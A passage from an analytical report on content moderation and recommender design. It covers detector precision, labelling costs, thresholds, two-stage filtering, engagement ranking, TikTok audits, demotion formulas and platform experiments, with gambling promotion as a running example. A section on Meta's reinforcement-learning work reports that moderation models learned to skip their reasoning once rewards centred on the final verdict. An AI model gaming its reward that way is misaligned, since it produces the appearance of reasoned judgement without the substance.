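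The near-moderated posts show the opposite effect. They are harder to judge, and Gemini wrongly flagged about one in nine of the acceptable ones, but its precision was still 0.80 because more than a third of the posts were violations. A vendor that tests its detector on a set that is half harmful can therefore report a higher precision than customers will get on ordinary traffic.

### How many labelled examples does a detector need?

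In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that reason from a written policy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that the larger model got every label right on 46.3% of items when applying several policies at once. The general model it was built from scored 32.5%, GPT-5 scored 43.2%, and Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI model, scored 52.2%.

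The 46.3% result comes from a strict measure, in which one wrong label makes the whole item count as wrong. A model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right only 47% of the time. On two public test sets with a single overall judgement, the larger model's F1 was 0.83 and 0.79. The 46.3% still matters for a platform that needs every label to be correct because each leads to a different action.

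OpenAI also admits that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, particularly on complex risks. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a classifier for chatbot conversations, trained on about 60,000 labelled records and another 107,000 scored by a larger model. The classifier scores 14 harm categories in one pass, without reading a policy or writing any text. None of the categories covers gambling. On requests, it had an F1 of 0.89, compared with 0.77 for the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard, which used three times as much computing power.

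That test came from Reflection, the AI company that developed the classifier, and followed the policy on which Reflection had trained it. On four public sets of requests with their original labels, the classifier's average F1 was 0.82, the same as Shieldstral's. Shieldstral did fairly well there but poorly on Bluesky, which is another sign that performance on chatbot conversations is a poor predictor of performance on social media.

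Tens of thousands of labels are expensive. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the labelling process at Meta. Policy staff label a few hundred items, then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers. Expanding to a few thousand labels usually takes several more months and raises labelling costs at least tenfold.

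They tried to get more from each label through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers to the same question and training makes the better ones more likely. Each answer receives a reward R, and the model learns from its advantage:

A = (R − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that group of answers. Suppose a model judges a casino video four times and is right twice. With a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so correct answers get an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. If all four answers are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the video.

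That helps to explain why, in Liu and colleagues' study, training on only the 61 examples where a model's repeated answers disagreed worked as well as training on all 677. Across three moderation tasks, models trained by reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples often matched models conventionally trained on tens of thousands. Meta does not name the tasks, so it is hard to judge how well these results would apply to gambling.

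When the method based its reward mainly on the final verdict, the models learned to skip the reasoning, and their explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. The researchers added rewards for adequate length and for reasoning that followed the policy. This raised F1 on one task from 0.49 to 0.61, although the margins of error overlap. The method needs fewer labels partly because it generates and grades many answers per example, which takes a lot of computing.

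### Choosing the threshold

A detector that produces scores lets the platform choose between kinds of error. Ovalle and colleagues first set their classifier's threshold so that it flagged no more than 5% of safe requests, and it caught 78.6% of harmful ones. When they allowed it to flag 10%, it caught 88.6%. If 2.7% of requests were harmful, as on Bluesky, the results for a million requests would be:

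| Safe requests flagged | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21,200 | 5,800 | 48,650 |
| 10% | 23,900 | 3,100 | 97,300 |

Each extra violation caught costs about 18 extra false flags. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm and on what happens after a flag. If the scores are accurate probabilities, a platform minimises its expected costs by flagging an item when

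p > F / (F + M)

where p is the probability of a violation, F is the cost of a false flag and M is the cost of a miss. Suppose a platform removes gambling adverts and considers it about as bad to remove a lawful one as to leave an unlawful one up. F and M are then equal, and the threshold is 0.5. For self-harm, suppose a flag only brings up a helpline. Offering it to someone who doesn't need it does little damage, so the platform might consider a miss 19 times as bad. The threshold is then 0.05.

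If the platform deleted self-harm posts instead, a false flag could remove someone's post about their recovery, so the threshold should be higher. The same category of harm may therefore need one threshold for showing a helpline and a much higher one for removing posts. Gambling may also need more than one threshold, because an advert does more damage when it reaches a child or a recovering addict than when it reaches a casual bettor.

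A raw score of 0.96 does not necessarily mean a 96% probability, so Bluesky's cut-offs of 0.96 for self-harm and 0.90 for sexual activity may be sound, even though this reasoning suggests that self-harm should have the lower one. The formula needs calibrated scores, meaning that about 80% of the items that score 0.8 are violations. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested two models that can read rules but return probabilities or choices instead of written answers. One model's confidence was often useful for deciding which cases to send to people, but it was not consistently calibrated. A platform therefore has to check the scores against a labelled sample of its own content.

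Thresholds are harder to use with reasoning models. These models usually reach a decision while reasoning, before they give a verdict, so nearly all their scores are close to 0 or 1. Ovalle and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash nearly matched their classifier's F1 on requests. But when they limited both to flagging 5% of safe requests, DeepSeek caught only 46.6% of the harmful ones, compared with 78.6% for the classifier. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model caught 66% of harmful requests under the same limit, but only 35% of harmful answers, compared with 93% for the classifier.

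Liu and colleagues found the same bunching at Meta and tried two remedies. Averaging the scores from several runs of reasoning helped a little, and most of the gain came from the first four runs. On another task, they had the model make a first decision, answer specific questions about the evidence and then decide again. Recall at 90% precision rose from 5% to 59%.

### Letting a cheap detector choose what the costly one reads

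Running the most accurate model on everything is expensive. Majumdar and colleagues paid up to $49 to have Gemini judge their 4,000 posts using written instructions, which is about $12,000 per million posts. At that price, checking the 1.14 billion posts they collected from Bluesky over ten months would cost about $14 million. An open model might be affordable for a network of that size, but the largest video platforms receive hundreds of millions of uploads a day.

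The usual solution has two stages. A fast classifier scores everything, and a slower model reads only the items it flags as suspicious. OpenAI does this with Safety Reasoner. In some cases it lets the user's session continue while the slower model checks the content, and steps in if it finds a problem.

*Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that TikTok uses in production. The first stage compares each new video with a bank of known high-risk videos and excludes 97.5% of uploads from further review. A larger model that understands both images and text then answers yes or no about the rest, and the probability of "yes" becomes the score. This uses 1.5% as much computation as running the larger model on everything. In a live trial covering 12 kinds of violation, the system took 41% more automatic actions than before, and precision improved by 19%.

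The first stage also eases the base-rate problem. Suppose 5,000 of a million videos break a rule, and the larger model catches 80% of the violations it reviews and wrongly flags 2% of the acceptable videos. Reviewing all the videos, it would catch 4,000 violations and make 19,900 false flags, for a precision of 0.17. If a first stage sent it only 25,000 videos, including 4,500 of the violations, it would catch 3,600 and make 410 false flags, for a precision of 0.90. That precision is optimistic, because the acceptable videos that get through will tend to resemble violations. If the larger model wrongly flagged 10% of them, precision would be 0.64, still well above 0.17.

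The system misses the 500 violations that the first stage dropped, because they never reach the larger model. A first stage built on known examples will probably miss new tactics most often, such as a casino promotion that looks like a cookery video. Its capacity also limits how many violations it can catch. If 2.7% of uploads broke the rules, a filter that passed on only 2.5% would miss some violations even if everything it passed on broke the rules.

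Published accuracy figures can hide these losses. *Filter-And-Refine* reports that the larger model achieved an F1 of 0.61, compared with 0.37 for an older classifier, but all 50,000 test videos were ones the first stage had passed on to the larger model. To measure how many violations the first stage misses, a platform has to check a random sample of the discarded videos. In the example above, a sample of 10,000 would contain about five violations.

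## Does ranking for engagement spread restricted content?

The damage from a missed violation depends partly on how many people see it, which the ranker determines in a feed. A ranker trained to predict engagement promotes whatever people engage with. If gambling clips bored people, the ranker would show few of them even without a ban. A ban changes the feed only when it removes items that the ranker would have shown, so enforcing it usually lowers the feed's predicted engagement.

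Creators respond to the same incentive. The casino video scored 0.205 under X's 2023 weights. If the man ended it with a dare that raised the predicted chance of a reply from 1% to 3%, the score would rise to 0.475, even though the casino and its licence were unchanged. Creators also learn from the rules how far they can go, as with the 59-second casino clips.

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) models this competition mathematically. Creators can invest in quality and in tricks that attract clicks, and users tolerate tricks only in content that is good enough. Creators therefore tend to increase both, and users can end up worse off than if the platform had recommended items at random. The model also suggests that a platform can misjudge an engagement metric by testing it on existing posts, because creators change what they make once the platform ranks by that metric.

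Platforms keep ranking for engagement because it holds people's attention. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that when Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Few large platforms rely on engagement alone, though. Meta combines more than 100 prediction models to rank Facebook's feed. Some predict comments or viewing time, while others predict whether a user will find a post worthwhile or whether the post is problematic enough to show less.

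Content can also benefit from engagement ranking without earning more engagement in total. Li and Gao studied posts about the 2024 US election on X. Among posts with equal total engagement, replies made up 33% of the engagement for low-credibility sources and 46% for high-credibility ones. Ranking by a weighted sum of engagement types lets likes and reposts make up for having fewer replies. In their simulation, changing the weights did little to narrow the gap in exposure between the two kinds of source, and sometimes widened it.

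### Zuckerberg's claim about the line

In November 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that "no matter where we draw the lines for what is allowed", people engage more on average with content as it gets close to the line, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it. He said this pattern held for almost every category of content. His examples included sexually suggestive photos and offensive posts that fell short of hate speech, but not gambling. The full text is in an email that Facebook (2020) sent to Dutch officials.

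Zuckerberg also argued that moving the line between allowed and banned content would not solve the problem. Suppose Facebook rated posts from 0 to 10 for provocation and banned everything above 8. If engagement rises with provocation, posts rated 7 or 8 will get the most engagement. If Facebook then bans everything above 6, posts rated 5 or 6 will take their place. This happens even if being near the line does not itself make posts more engaging. His remedy was to reduce a post's distribution as it approached the line, to discourage creators from moving closer.

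Zuckerberg based the claim on company research that his note does not present. He did not define engagement or explain how Facebook measured a post's distance from the line. The claim is more believable because he was admitting that the product rewarded content its users disliked, but he was also promoting Facebook's solution.

Independent studies partly support the claim that ranking for engagement spreads restricted content. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) found that Twitter's engagement-based feed selected more emotional posts, and more posts hostile to political opponents, than a chronological feed did. The posts selected for engagement did not match what users said they wanted, particularly on politics. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), feeds based on young adults'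 stated preferences differed more from an engagement-maximising feed than a random feed did. Both results are consistent with people engaging with things they don't want, but neither study measured how close a post was to breaking a rule.

In some comparisons, however, chronological feeds showed more bad content than ranked feeds. In the 2020 experiment, the chronological feed increased the share of views going to untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Twitter users with a chronological feed saw about 8% more "marginally abusive" posts. Cunningham and colleagues note that the ranked feeds in these comparisons also used signals of quality. A platform can evidently rank mainly for engagement and still show less bad content than a chronological feed, if it adds enough safeguards.

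### What Kuaishou's viewers watched and reported

Data from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with over 300 million daily users, show no such link between engagement and unwanted content. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) analysed a month of viewing from 2022 by the 7,601 users who had clicked "Report" or "Do not recommend" at least once. Together, these users had watched videos 56 million times.

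Reported and unreported videos had the same distribution of watch time, measured as a share of each video's length. In both groups, viewers skipped many videos almost at once and watched many others to the end. Ranking videos to maximise watch time would therefore have done little to promote or suppress the reported ones. Even after reporting a video, about 8% of these users saw it again.

This doesn't refute Zuckerberg, because the two claims concern different content and different behaviour. Viewers may report harmless content and leave borderline content unreported. One viewer might click "Do not recommend" on a harmless cooking video because she dislikes the cook, while thousands of people enjoy a borderline casino clip and never report it. Watch time also differs from commenting. A man who leaves a furious comment under a ten-second clip adds at most a few seconds of watch time but may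 add a lot to a score that rewards comments.

The comparison may also hide a real difference. About 60% of the users reported at most one video in 1,000, so the unreported group must contain many videos that people disliked.

Kuaishou's ranker had also already selected the videos these people saw. If it mostly picks videos with high predicted watch times, the videos it shows will have similar watch times, whatever the pattern across all videos on the app. Cunningham and colleagues give a similar warning about feeds that rank by both engagement and quality. Suppose a feed shows only items whose engagement and quality scores add up to at least 10. An item with a quality score of 3 then needs an engagement score of at least 7, while one with a quality score of 8 needs only 2. Low-quality items will look more engaging than high-quality ones in that feed, even if the two scores are unrelated across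 all items.

### Thirty automated accounts on TikTok

Researchers outside a platform can avoid some of these problems by creating accounts and controlling what those accounts watch. For *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026) ran 30 new TikTok accounts with US internet addresses in the first week of January 2026. On the first day, half searched for expressions of distress, such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and half searched for support, such as "depression help". Each account then scrolled through 40 recommended videos a day.

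An AI model classified each video as about mental health or not, based on what was on the screen. "Engaged" accounts watched mental health videos for about 32 seconds and skipped the rest after about seven. "Avoidant" accounts did the reverse, and "passive" accounts watched everything for six to eight seconds. Combining the two kinds of search with the three kinds of behaviour gave six personas, with five accounts each.

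| Behaviour | Mental-health videos | Potentially harmful videos | Harmful, after distress search | Harmful, after help search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged | 45% | 22.5% | 27.2% | 17.8% |
| Passive | 18% | 16.0% | 18.9% | 13.0% |
| Avoidant | 12% | 10.3% | 11.7% | 8.8% |

On TikTok, engaged accounts saw almost four times as many mental-health videos as avoidant accounts, but only about twice as many potentially harmful videos. The recommender seems to have responded more to the videos' topic than to whether they were harmful. Searching for help reduced the share of potentially harmful videos but came nowhere near eliminating them.

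"Potentially harmful" is a broad label here. The largest groups were videos that encouraged people to diagnose themselves and videos that dismissed real distress with "good vibes only" messages, although suicide and self-harm videos also appeared. An AI model assigned the labels, and its F1 was only 0.65 measured against one person's judgements of 100 videos.

At least 98.5% of daily sessions contained a potentially harmful video, but that figure adds little to the averages. If a session has 40 videos and each has a 10% chance of being harmful, about 98.5% of sessions will contain at least one harmful video. Labelling errors can also inflate the figure. A model that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless videos would flag at least one video in 87% of sessions, even if the feed contained no harmful videos.

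The paper gives a second rate of harmful videos for engaged accounts, 42.4%, which excludes videos watched during the searches. Those videos were only about 5% of the total, so excluding them could not nearly double the rate from 22.5%. The 22.5% figure therefore looks more reliable.

Jamie and colleagues conclude that a single search for mental-health content has a lasting effect on a TikTok feed, because even accounts that avoided mental-health videos kept seeing them. However, every account in the audit had searched for this content, so the audit can't show how many of these videos TikTok would recommend to any new user without a search.

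### What automated accounts can show about people

Researchers can use automated accounts to test how a recommender responds to a fixed pattern of behaviour, because they can vary one thing and hold the rest constant. These tests don't measure how many people behave that way, and a depressed teenager is unlikely to watch every sad video for half a minute and skip everything else after seven seconds. They also don't measure whether the videos harm the people who watch them.

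Audit results can also go out of date quickly. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, spent about nine person-months repeating earlier audits. In a 2022 audit, following an account had the strongest effect on the feed, but when the team repeated it in early 2025, watch time had the strongest effect. The conclusions also changed with the choice of metric and with small changes in how the test accounts behaved. Data the team obtained from TikTok under EU privacy law suggested that the recommender had sometimes ignored the test accounts' likes and follows.

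*TikTok and Eating Disorders*, a review, describes a study of more than a million videos shown to people who had donated their TikTok records. TikTok showed users with eating disorders more videos about dieting and appearance than it showed other users, and more that promoted eating disorders, regardless of what they had liked. The study used data from real users, but they may have lingered on such videos without liking them, so it is hard to separate TikTok's contribution from their own.

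The Molly Rose Foundation, a British charity, tested TikTok and Instagram with accounts posing as a 15-year-old girl who had already engaged with content about suicide, self-harm or depression. *TikTok and Instagram accused of pushing suicide-related content to teens* (Galvin, 2025) reports that nearly every video the platforms then recommended was about those subjects. The test shows how narrow a feed can become after such engagement, but not what a typical 15-year-old sees.

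In *AutoLike*, Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025) designed software to learn by trial and error which actions steer a feed toward a chosen kind of content. This would have required thousands of videos per run, so they tested a simpler version on TikTok. It liked any video that a classifier matched to the target, skipped the rest, and usually stopped the first phase after 100 to 125 videos. They then had it skip through 50 more to test whether the effect lasted.

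An account that liked pet videos got about three times as many of them as a control account that only scrolled. An account that liked anything sad got no more sad videos than the control. But an account that liked sad videos about mental health got twice as many of them as the control by the end of the first phase and three times as many by the end of the second, after it had stopped liking anything. Le and colleagues suspect that TikTok personalises by topic more than by mood. Each result comes from a single run of roughly 150 to 175 videos, so the exact multiples are unreliable.

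### Gambling in the feed

If TikTok does personalise mainly by topic, gambling should be easy for it to detect, since betting clips are about as distinctive as pet videos. But the available evidence on gambling is weaker than the evidence on mental health, and it doesn't directly test this.

For *Pathways to parlays*, DiGravio and Horowitz (2026) registered TikTok, Instagram and YouTube accounts as 15-year-olds in US cities where online gambling is legal only for adults. All three platforms showed these accounts gambling promotions, nearly all from athletes, influencers and other paid partners rather than from the gambling companies' own accounts. Instagram hid the official page of DraftKings, a betting company, but showed athletes' posts advertising it. TikTok had apparently recognised one slot-machine video as gambling content, because its software had tagged the video "FanDuel Casino"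 and "slot game", but the video was still available to a test account.

DiGravio and Horowitz found the posts by searching for gambling terms, so their audit shows that children can reach such posts, but not how often a feed recommends them. They also selected examples instead of counting a sample, so the audit gives no rate.

The evidence about feeds is self-reported. Common Sense Media (2026), a US non-profit, surveyed more than 1,000 boys aged 11 to 17. Nearly half of those who gambled said they had seen online material promoting it, most of it through algorithmic recommendations. Nearly six in ten boys exposed to gambling content said it had appeared in their feeds without their looking for it. Boys and young men interviewed for Britain's Gambling Commission also described seeing gambling content daily, much of it in feeds.

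Boys may not know why a video appeared, and they may not count lingering on a betting clip as seeking it out. The survey also found that boys who saw promotional material tended to spend more on gambling. The material may have encouraged them, but a boy who already bets is also more likely to watch betting clips, which would lead an engagement-based ranker to show him more of them. Separating these two explanations would require an audit like the one by Jamie and colleagues, with engaged and avoidant accounts and a control that never searched for gambling.

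### How Meta changed course

Facebook adopted Zuckerberg's remedy and later published the rules for it. *Sharing Our Content Distribution Guidelines* (2021) announced a list of the content that Facebook demoted, and an update that December revised the definition of borderline content. In October 2023, Meta withdrew the separate guideline on borderline content "because we take a personalized ranking approach" to it, according to the change log in its *Content Distribution Guidelines*.

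Meta's *Types of Content We Demote* explains that the company now makes borderline content less visible "for those who prefer not to see it". Its examples include sexually suggestive poses, profanity, borderline hate speech and gory images.

The change preceded a wider retreat from content moderation but was consistent with it. In January 2025 Zuckerberg complained of "too many mistakes and too much censorship" (Hendrix, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations*). In July 2025 Meta removed another 14 demotion guidelines, including those on sensationalist health content and unsafe reporting about suicide.

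There is a reasonable case for personalising the demotion of borderline posts. These posts break no rule, people's tastes differ, and demoting a post for everyone penalises its creator for lawful content that many viewers want. Zuckerberg's 2018 note proposed letting people opt out of the demotion. But it would have applied by default, so most borderline posts would still have lost much of their audience.

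Demoting provocative clips only for viewers who dislike them gives creators less reason to avoid making them than demoting them for everyone. Suppose an ordinary clip gets 1,000 views and a more provocative version would get 1,300. If the platform halves the provocative version's views for everyone, it gets 650, so the creator does better with the ordinary clip. If the platform halves views only among the 30% of viewers who dislike such clips, the provocative version gets 1,105, which is still more than the ordinary clip.

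How much borderline content people see also depends on how Meta learns their preferences. Meta lets people adjust how strongly it demotes problematic content, but Cunningham and colleagues report that few people use such controls on most platforms. If Meta instead infers preferences from engagement, it will keep showing borderline posts to the people Zuckerberg described in 2018, who click on such posts and later say they dislike them.

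Meta still reduces the reach of some posts for everyone. Its *Content Likely Violating our Community Standards* covers posts that its systems flag as probably breaking a rule, including posts promoting restricted goods or services. A post promoting an apparently unlawful casino could therefore lose reach among all users, while a lawful clip that makes betting look glamorous might lose reach only among people who dislike such clips.

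## How can a recommender enforce a restriction, and what follows?

To enforce a restriction in a feed, a platform has to combine two predictions about each item: how much engagement it will draw (e) and how likely it is to break the rule (p). It can do so in three basic ways:

- Exclusion drops every item whose p is above a threshold t, then ranks the rest by engagement.
- A penalty ranks every item by e − w × p. The weight w is the amount of engagement the platform will give up to avoid one certain violation.
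- A cap picks the items with the highest total engagement, provided that their values of p add up to no more than a limit c. That sum is the number of violations the platform should expect in the feed.

Suppose a feed has room for three videos and the platform has five to choose from. With t = 0.5, w = 10 and c = 0.5, the methods order them like this:

| Video | e | p | Engagement only | Exclusion | Penalty (score) | Cap |
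|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casino bonus clip | 10 | 0.90 | 1st | Dropped | 5th (1.0) | Not chosen |
| Poker coach | 8 | 0.40 | 2nd | 1st | 3rd (4.0) | 1st |
| News report on betting | 7 | 0.20 | 3rd | 2nd | 2nd (5.0) | Not chosen |
| Football highlights | 6 | 0.05 | 4th | 3rd | 1st (5.5) | 2nd |
| Cookery video | 3 | 0.00 | 5th | 4th | 4th (3.0) | 3rd |

Only exclusion keeps the casino clip out no matter how engaging it is. Under the penalty, a casino clip with an engagement score of 15 would get 6.0 and rank first. The weight also has to be large enough to change the ranking. With w = 2, the order would be the same as for engagement alone.

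The cap allows the poker coach but not the news report, even though the report is less likely to break the rule. Showing the coach, the report and the football together would exceed the limit, with 0.65 expected violations. Of the sets within the limit, the one with the coach, football and cookery has the highest total engagement. No penalty weight would produce that feed, because the weight would have to be below 5 to rank the coach above the report and above 20 to rank the cookery video above the report. With thousands of candidates instead of five, a cap and a well-chosen penalty usually give similar feeds.

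A looser cap of 1.2 would let the casino clip back in, alongside the news report and the football. A cap is therefore a poor way to enforce a ban, though it suits a platform that wants to limit how much borderline content each person sees. Under exclusion, a video with a p of 0.49 keeps its full audience and one with 0.51 loses all of it, although the detector gives them almost the same score. A platform could reasonably exclude promotions for casinos it knows to be unlicensed and apply a penalty to clips it is unsure about.

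### A filter with a guarantee

Exclusion requires a threshold, and conformal risk control is a statistical method for choosing one that keeps average exposure below a target. De Toni and colleagues applied it to the Kuaishou data, using the viewers' own "Report" and "Do not recommend" clicks as flags. The method has four steps:

1. Set a target α, such as 1% of recommended videos flagged.
2. Set aside a calibration set of n users whose flags are known and whose data did not train the ranker.
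3. For each possible threshold, filter every user's list and calculate the share of the remaining videos that the user flagged. The average of those shares is the observed risk, R.
4. Choose the loosest threshold for which n/(n+1) × R + 1/(n+1) ≤ α.

With 999 users and a 1% target, the rule becomes 0.999 × R + 0.001 ≤ 0.01, so the observed risk can be at most about 0.90%. The added 0.001, or 1/(n+1), is a safety margin that assumes the worst case, that the next user flags everything. The shares for the 999 known users can add up to at most 9, and adding 1 for the next user gives 10 out of 1,000, or 1%.

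Suppose a loose filter leaves an observed risk of 1.0%, a medium one 0.88% and a strict one 0.6%. The platform should choose the medium filter, because the loose one meets the 1% target on past users but leaves no margin for the next user. The required margin shrinks as the calibration set grows. With 9,999 users the observed risk could be as high as 0.99%, but with only 99 users it would have to be zero.

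The proof also requires that a stricter filter never increases the risk. This condition can fail when the risk is the share of videos that a user flagged. If the user flagged one video in ten and the filter removes an unflagged one, the share rises from 1/10 to 1/9. The usual fix is to assign each threshold the highest risk found at that threshold or any stricter one.

In tests on lists of up to 20 videos, the method met its targets with all four scoring models De Toni and colleagues tried. However, filtering alone left some lists short, and ranking quality fell sharply as the target became stricter. The problem is worst when the filter uses predicted relevance as its score, because it removes the least relevant videos first. If the unwanted video has the highest score, the filter has to empty the list to remove it.

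They therefore filled the gaps with videos the user had already been shown and not flagged, which preserved more of the ranking quality. At first this broke the guarantee, because some users skipped a video the first time and flagged it the second. Reusing only videos the user had watched restored the guarantee but left fewer replacements.

The guarantee has important limits for harms such as gambling promotion. It applies only to the average across users, so a 1% average could mean that everyone sees 1%, or that a tenth of users see 10% and the rest see none. If that tenth are recovering gamblers, the platform meets its target without protecting the people the rule was for. The guarantee also assumes that future users and videos resemble past ones, which stops being true when casinos invent a new kind of advert.

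The limit also covers only what people flag, and most of the Kuaishou users rarely flagged anything. If users flag one in ten unwanted videos, a 1% limit on flagged videos allows about 10% of recommended videos to be unwanted. The few users who frequently flag videos have the most influence on the threshold, so everyone else gets a stricter filter than their own flags would justify.

Content that a user doesn't want is also different from content that a platform forbids. A man with a gambling problem may watch every casino clip to the end and never flag one. The method would then treat those clips as safe for him and might even use them as replacements. A platform enforcing a ban should use reviewers' judgements under its content policy instead of users' flags. The mathematics works with either.

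Reviewing enough videos would take a lot of work, because a forbidden category may be so rare that the target has to be very low. For a target of 0.01%, the safety margin requires at least 9,999 calibration lists, even if reviewers find no violations. At 20 videos per list, that is almost 200,000 videos.

### Asking a language model which video is worse

A language model can order a feed without estimating any probabilities. In *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content*, Oak, Haroon and colleagues (2025) gave a model two items at a time and prompted it to pick the more harmful one or answer "neither". An item got a point each time the model picked it, and the items with the most points went to the bottom of the list. The "neither" option keeps harmless videos from getting points when they are compared with each other.

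One version of the prompt defined harm with a list that included "Gambling videos and gambling promotion", which many safety taxonomies leave out. A platform could adapt the method to a new restriction by editing that list, without retraining.

The tests used simulated lists of 20 YouTube videos, which the model judged from their text. When six of the 20 were harmful, the first harmful one appeared on average at these positions:

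| Method of ordering | Position of first harmful video |
|---|---|
| Original order | 2.9 |
| Perspective API's toxicity score | 3.5 |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | 4.1 |
| GPT-3.5, comparing pairs with a definition of harm | 5.4 |
| Perfect order | 15 |

GPT-3.5 did best, but a viewer would still typically see a harmful video among the first six. A current model would probably do better. The comparison favors GPT-3.5 because Perspective API was built to detect rude and abusive comments, not clickbait or gambling. On a set of hate-speech posts, the three tools performed almost equally well.

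Comparing pairs takes many questions. Oak and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders to offset any preference for the first item, so a list of 20, which contains 190 pairs, takes 380 questions. A list of 50 would take 2,450. Reordering the list also doesn't remove anything from it, so a viewer who keeps scrolling will eventually reach the harmful videos. The method is a form of demotion and can't enforce a ban by itself.

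### Two trials on Nextdoor

Platforms rarely publish experiments on how filtering affects their users. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours who join with their real names and addresses. Each trial had 100,000 members, half with a filter and half without. Nextdoor built the filters and supplied the data, but the researchers controlled the analysis and the decision to publish.

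The 2022 trial covered comments in the United States. Nextdoor hid a comment if a member had reported it as hurtful or harmful and a model predicted that volunteer moderators would vote to remove it. Members could click to show hidden comments but did so less than 1% of the time. The filter cut views of offensive comments by only 12%, probably because many people had read a comment before anyone reported it.

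In the second trial, which began in November 2023 in four English-speaking countries, Nextdoor scored posts and comments for toxicity almost as soon as members wrote them. It hid those with high scores from the newsfeed and withheld notifications about high-scoring posts. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%, and views of offensive comments fell by about 70%.

In both trials, the researchers detected no change in how often members visited, how much they read or how much they posted. Members with the filter did not write fewer offensive posts or comments either. The one exception was in the second trial, where the average toxicity of the comments members viewed fell slightly more with the filter than without it.

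Platforms can take this as fairly good evidence that this particular filter reduces engagement very little. It is weaker evidence about restrictions in general, because offensive posts were extremely rare to begin with. In the second trial, members without the filter saw an average of 148 posts in the 60 days after they joined the trial, of which 0.085 were offensive, or about one view in 1,750. Removing so few posts could hardly have changed how much people used the site, whatever they thought of the posts.

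The trial might also have missed a loss of visits large enough to matter to a company. Grüning and Katsaros estimate that they could reliably detect effects as small as 0.02 standard deviations. That is roughly 0.9 visits, or about 7% of the average of 12, because some members visit far more often than others.

Removing gambling promotion could affect a platform quite differently from removing offensive speech. Few people visit a neighbourhood site to read insults, but plenty of sports fans enjoy betting clips, and the clips may make up a large part of some fans' feeds. A platform that removed those clips might also lose advertising from bookmakers, which a count of visits would not show.

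A much larger change to the feed did reduce use. In an experiment with users of Hindi-language content, *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) found that replacing personalised recommendations with random posts cut time online by 35% over a month. Users shared 20% fewer toxic posts, but those who had previously seen the least toxic content saw more of it. Random posts are a crude substitute for a filter because they remove content a person likes along with toxic content.

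Hiding content may not reform the people who write it, but the Nextdoor trials are a weak test of this because they randomised who had the filter, not whose posts it hid. If a member with the filter wrote an insult, neighbours without it could still read it, so writers in both groups lost about the same share of their audience. The trials tested whether people write fewer offensive posts when they see fewer, and found no sign that they do.

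Even that finding is imprecise, because each group of 50,000 in the second trial wrote only about 100 offensive comments in 60 days. If the filter had reduced that number to 80, the difference could easily have looked like chance.

### Reordering three feeds for six months

Researchers can also change a feed without the platform's help. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), 9,386 people in the United States installed a browser extension that altered their Facebook, X and Reddit feeds on desktop computers. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 presidential election. Participants kept their normal feeds or got one of five alternatives, most of which aimed to reduce hostility between Democrats and Republicans.

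One alternative used a penalty much like the one in the formula above. It scored each post as bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity, where "bridging" covers qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and "persuasion" covers things like moral outrage. It removed nothing, but on average it moved posts by about 30% of the length of the list. Time on the three sites changed as follows:

| Site | Average minutes a day | Change, all five alternatives | Change, penalty on toxic posts |
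|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 5.6 | −0.37 | −0.37 |
| X | 3.0 | +0.32 | +0.48 |
| Reddit | 1.8 | −0.20 | −0.22 |

Stray and colleagues call the effects on engagement small and sometimes positive. The effects are small in minutes, but the 0.37 minutes lost on Facebook is nearly 7% of the time participants spent there, which the company would probably consider a serious loss. Participants spent about 16% more time on X under the penalty, so its usual ranking evidently did not maximise their time there. Some participants may also have switched to their phones, where the extension could not work.

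The alternatives reduced political hostility slightly. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

Participants also reported somewhat worse experiences. The survey asked whether they had learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, seen something that affected them badly, or seen content they considered bad for the world. The combined score fell by 0.038 standard deviations across all five alternatives. Most of the decline came from two alternatives that inserted new posts. One added news stories, and the other replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about the parties. The alternative that demoted toxic posts had a smaller decline of 0.016, which could be due to chance.

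The decline is therefore weak evidence against demotion, but it does show that the replacement content matters. If a platform removes a casino clip from someone's feed, it has to show something else, which may annoy them more than the clip did. The survey results are also less certain than the figures for time, because only 3,739 people completed the final survey.

The extension couldn't test whether demotion discourages creators, as Zuckerberg's 2018 plan assumed, because it changed the feeds of only a few thousand readers.

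### Silent demotion or removal with notice

Creators can respond to a restriction only if they realise it has affected them. Platforms usually tell creators when they remove a post, but often don't when they demote one. A creator whose casino clip gets 400 views instead of 1,000 may conclude that the platform demoted it, that it was dull, or that it was posted at the wrong time of day.

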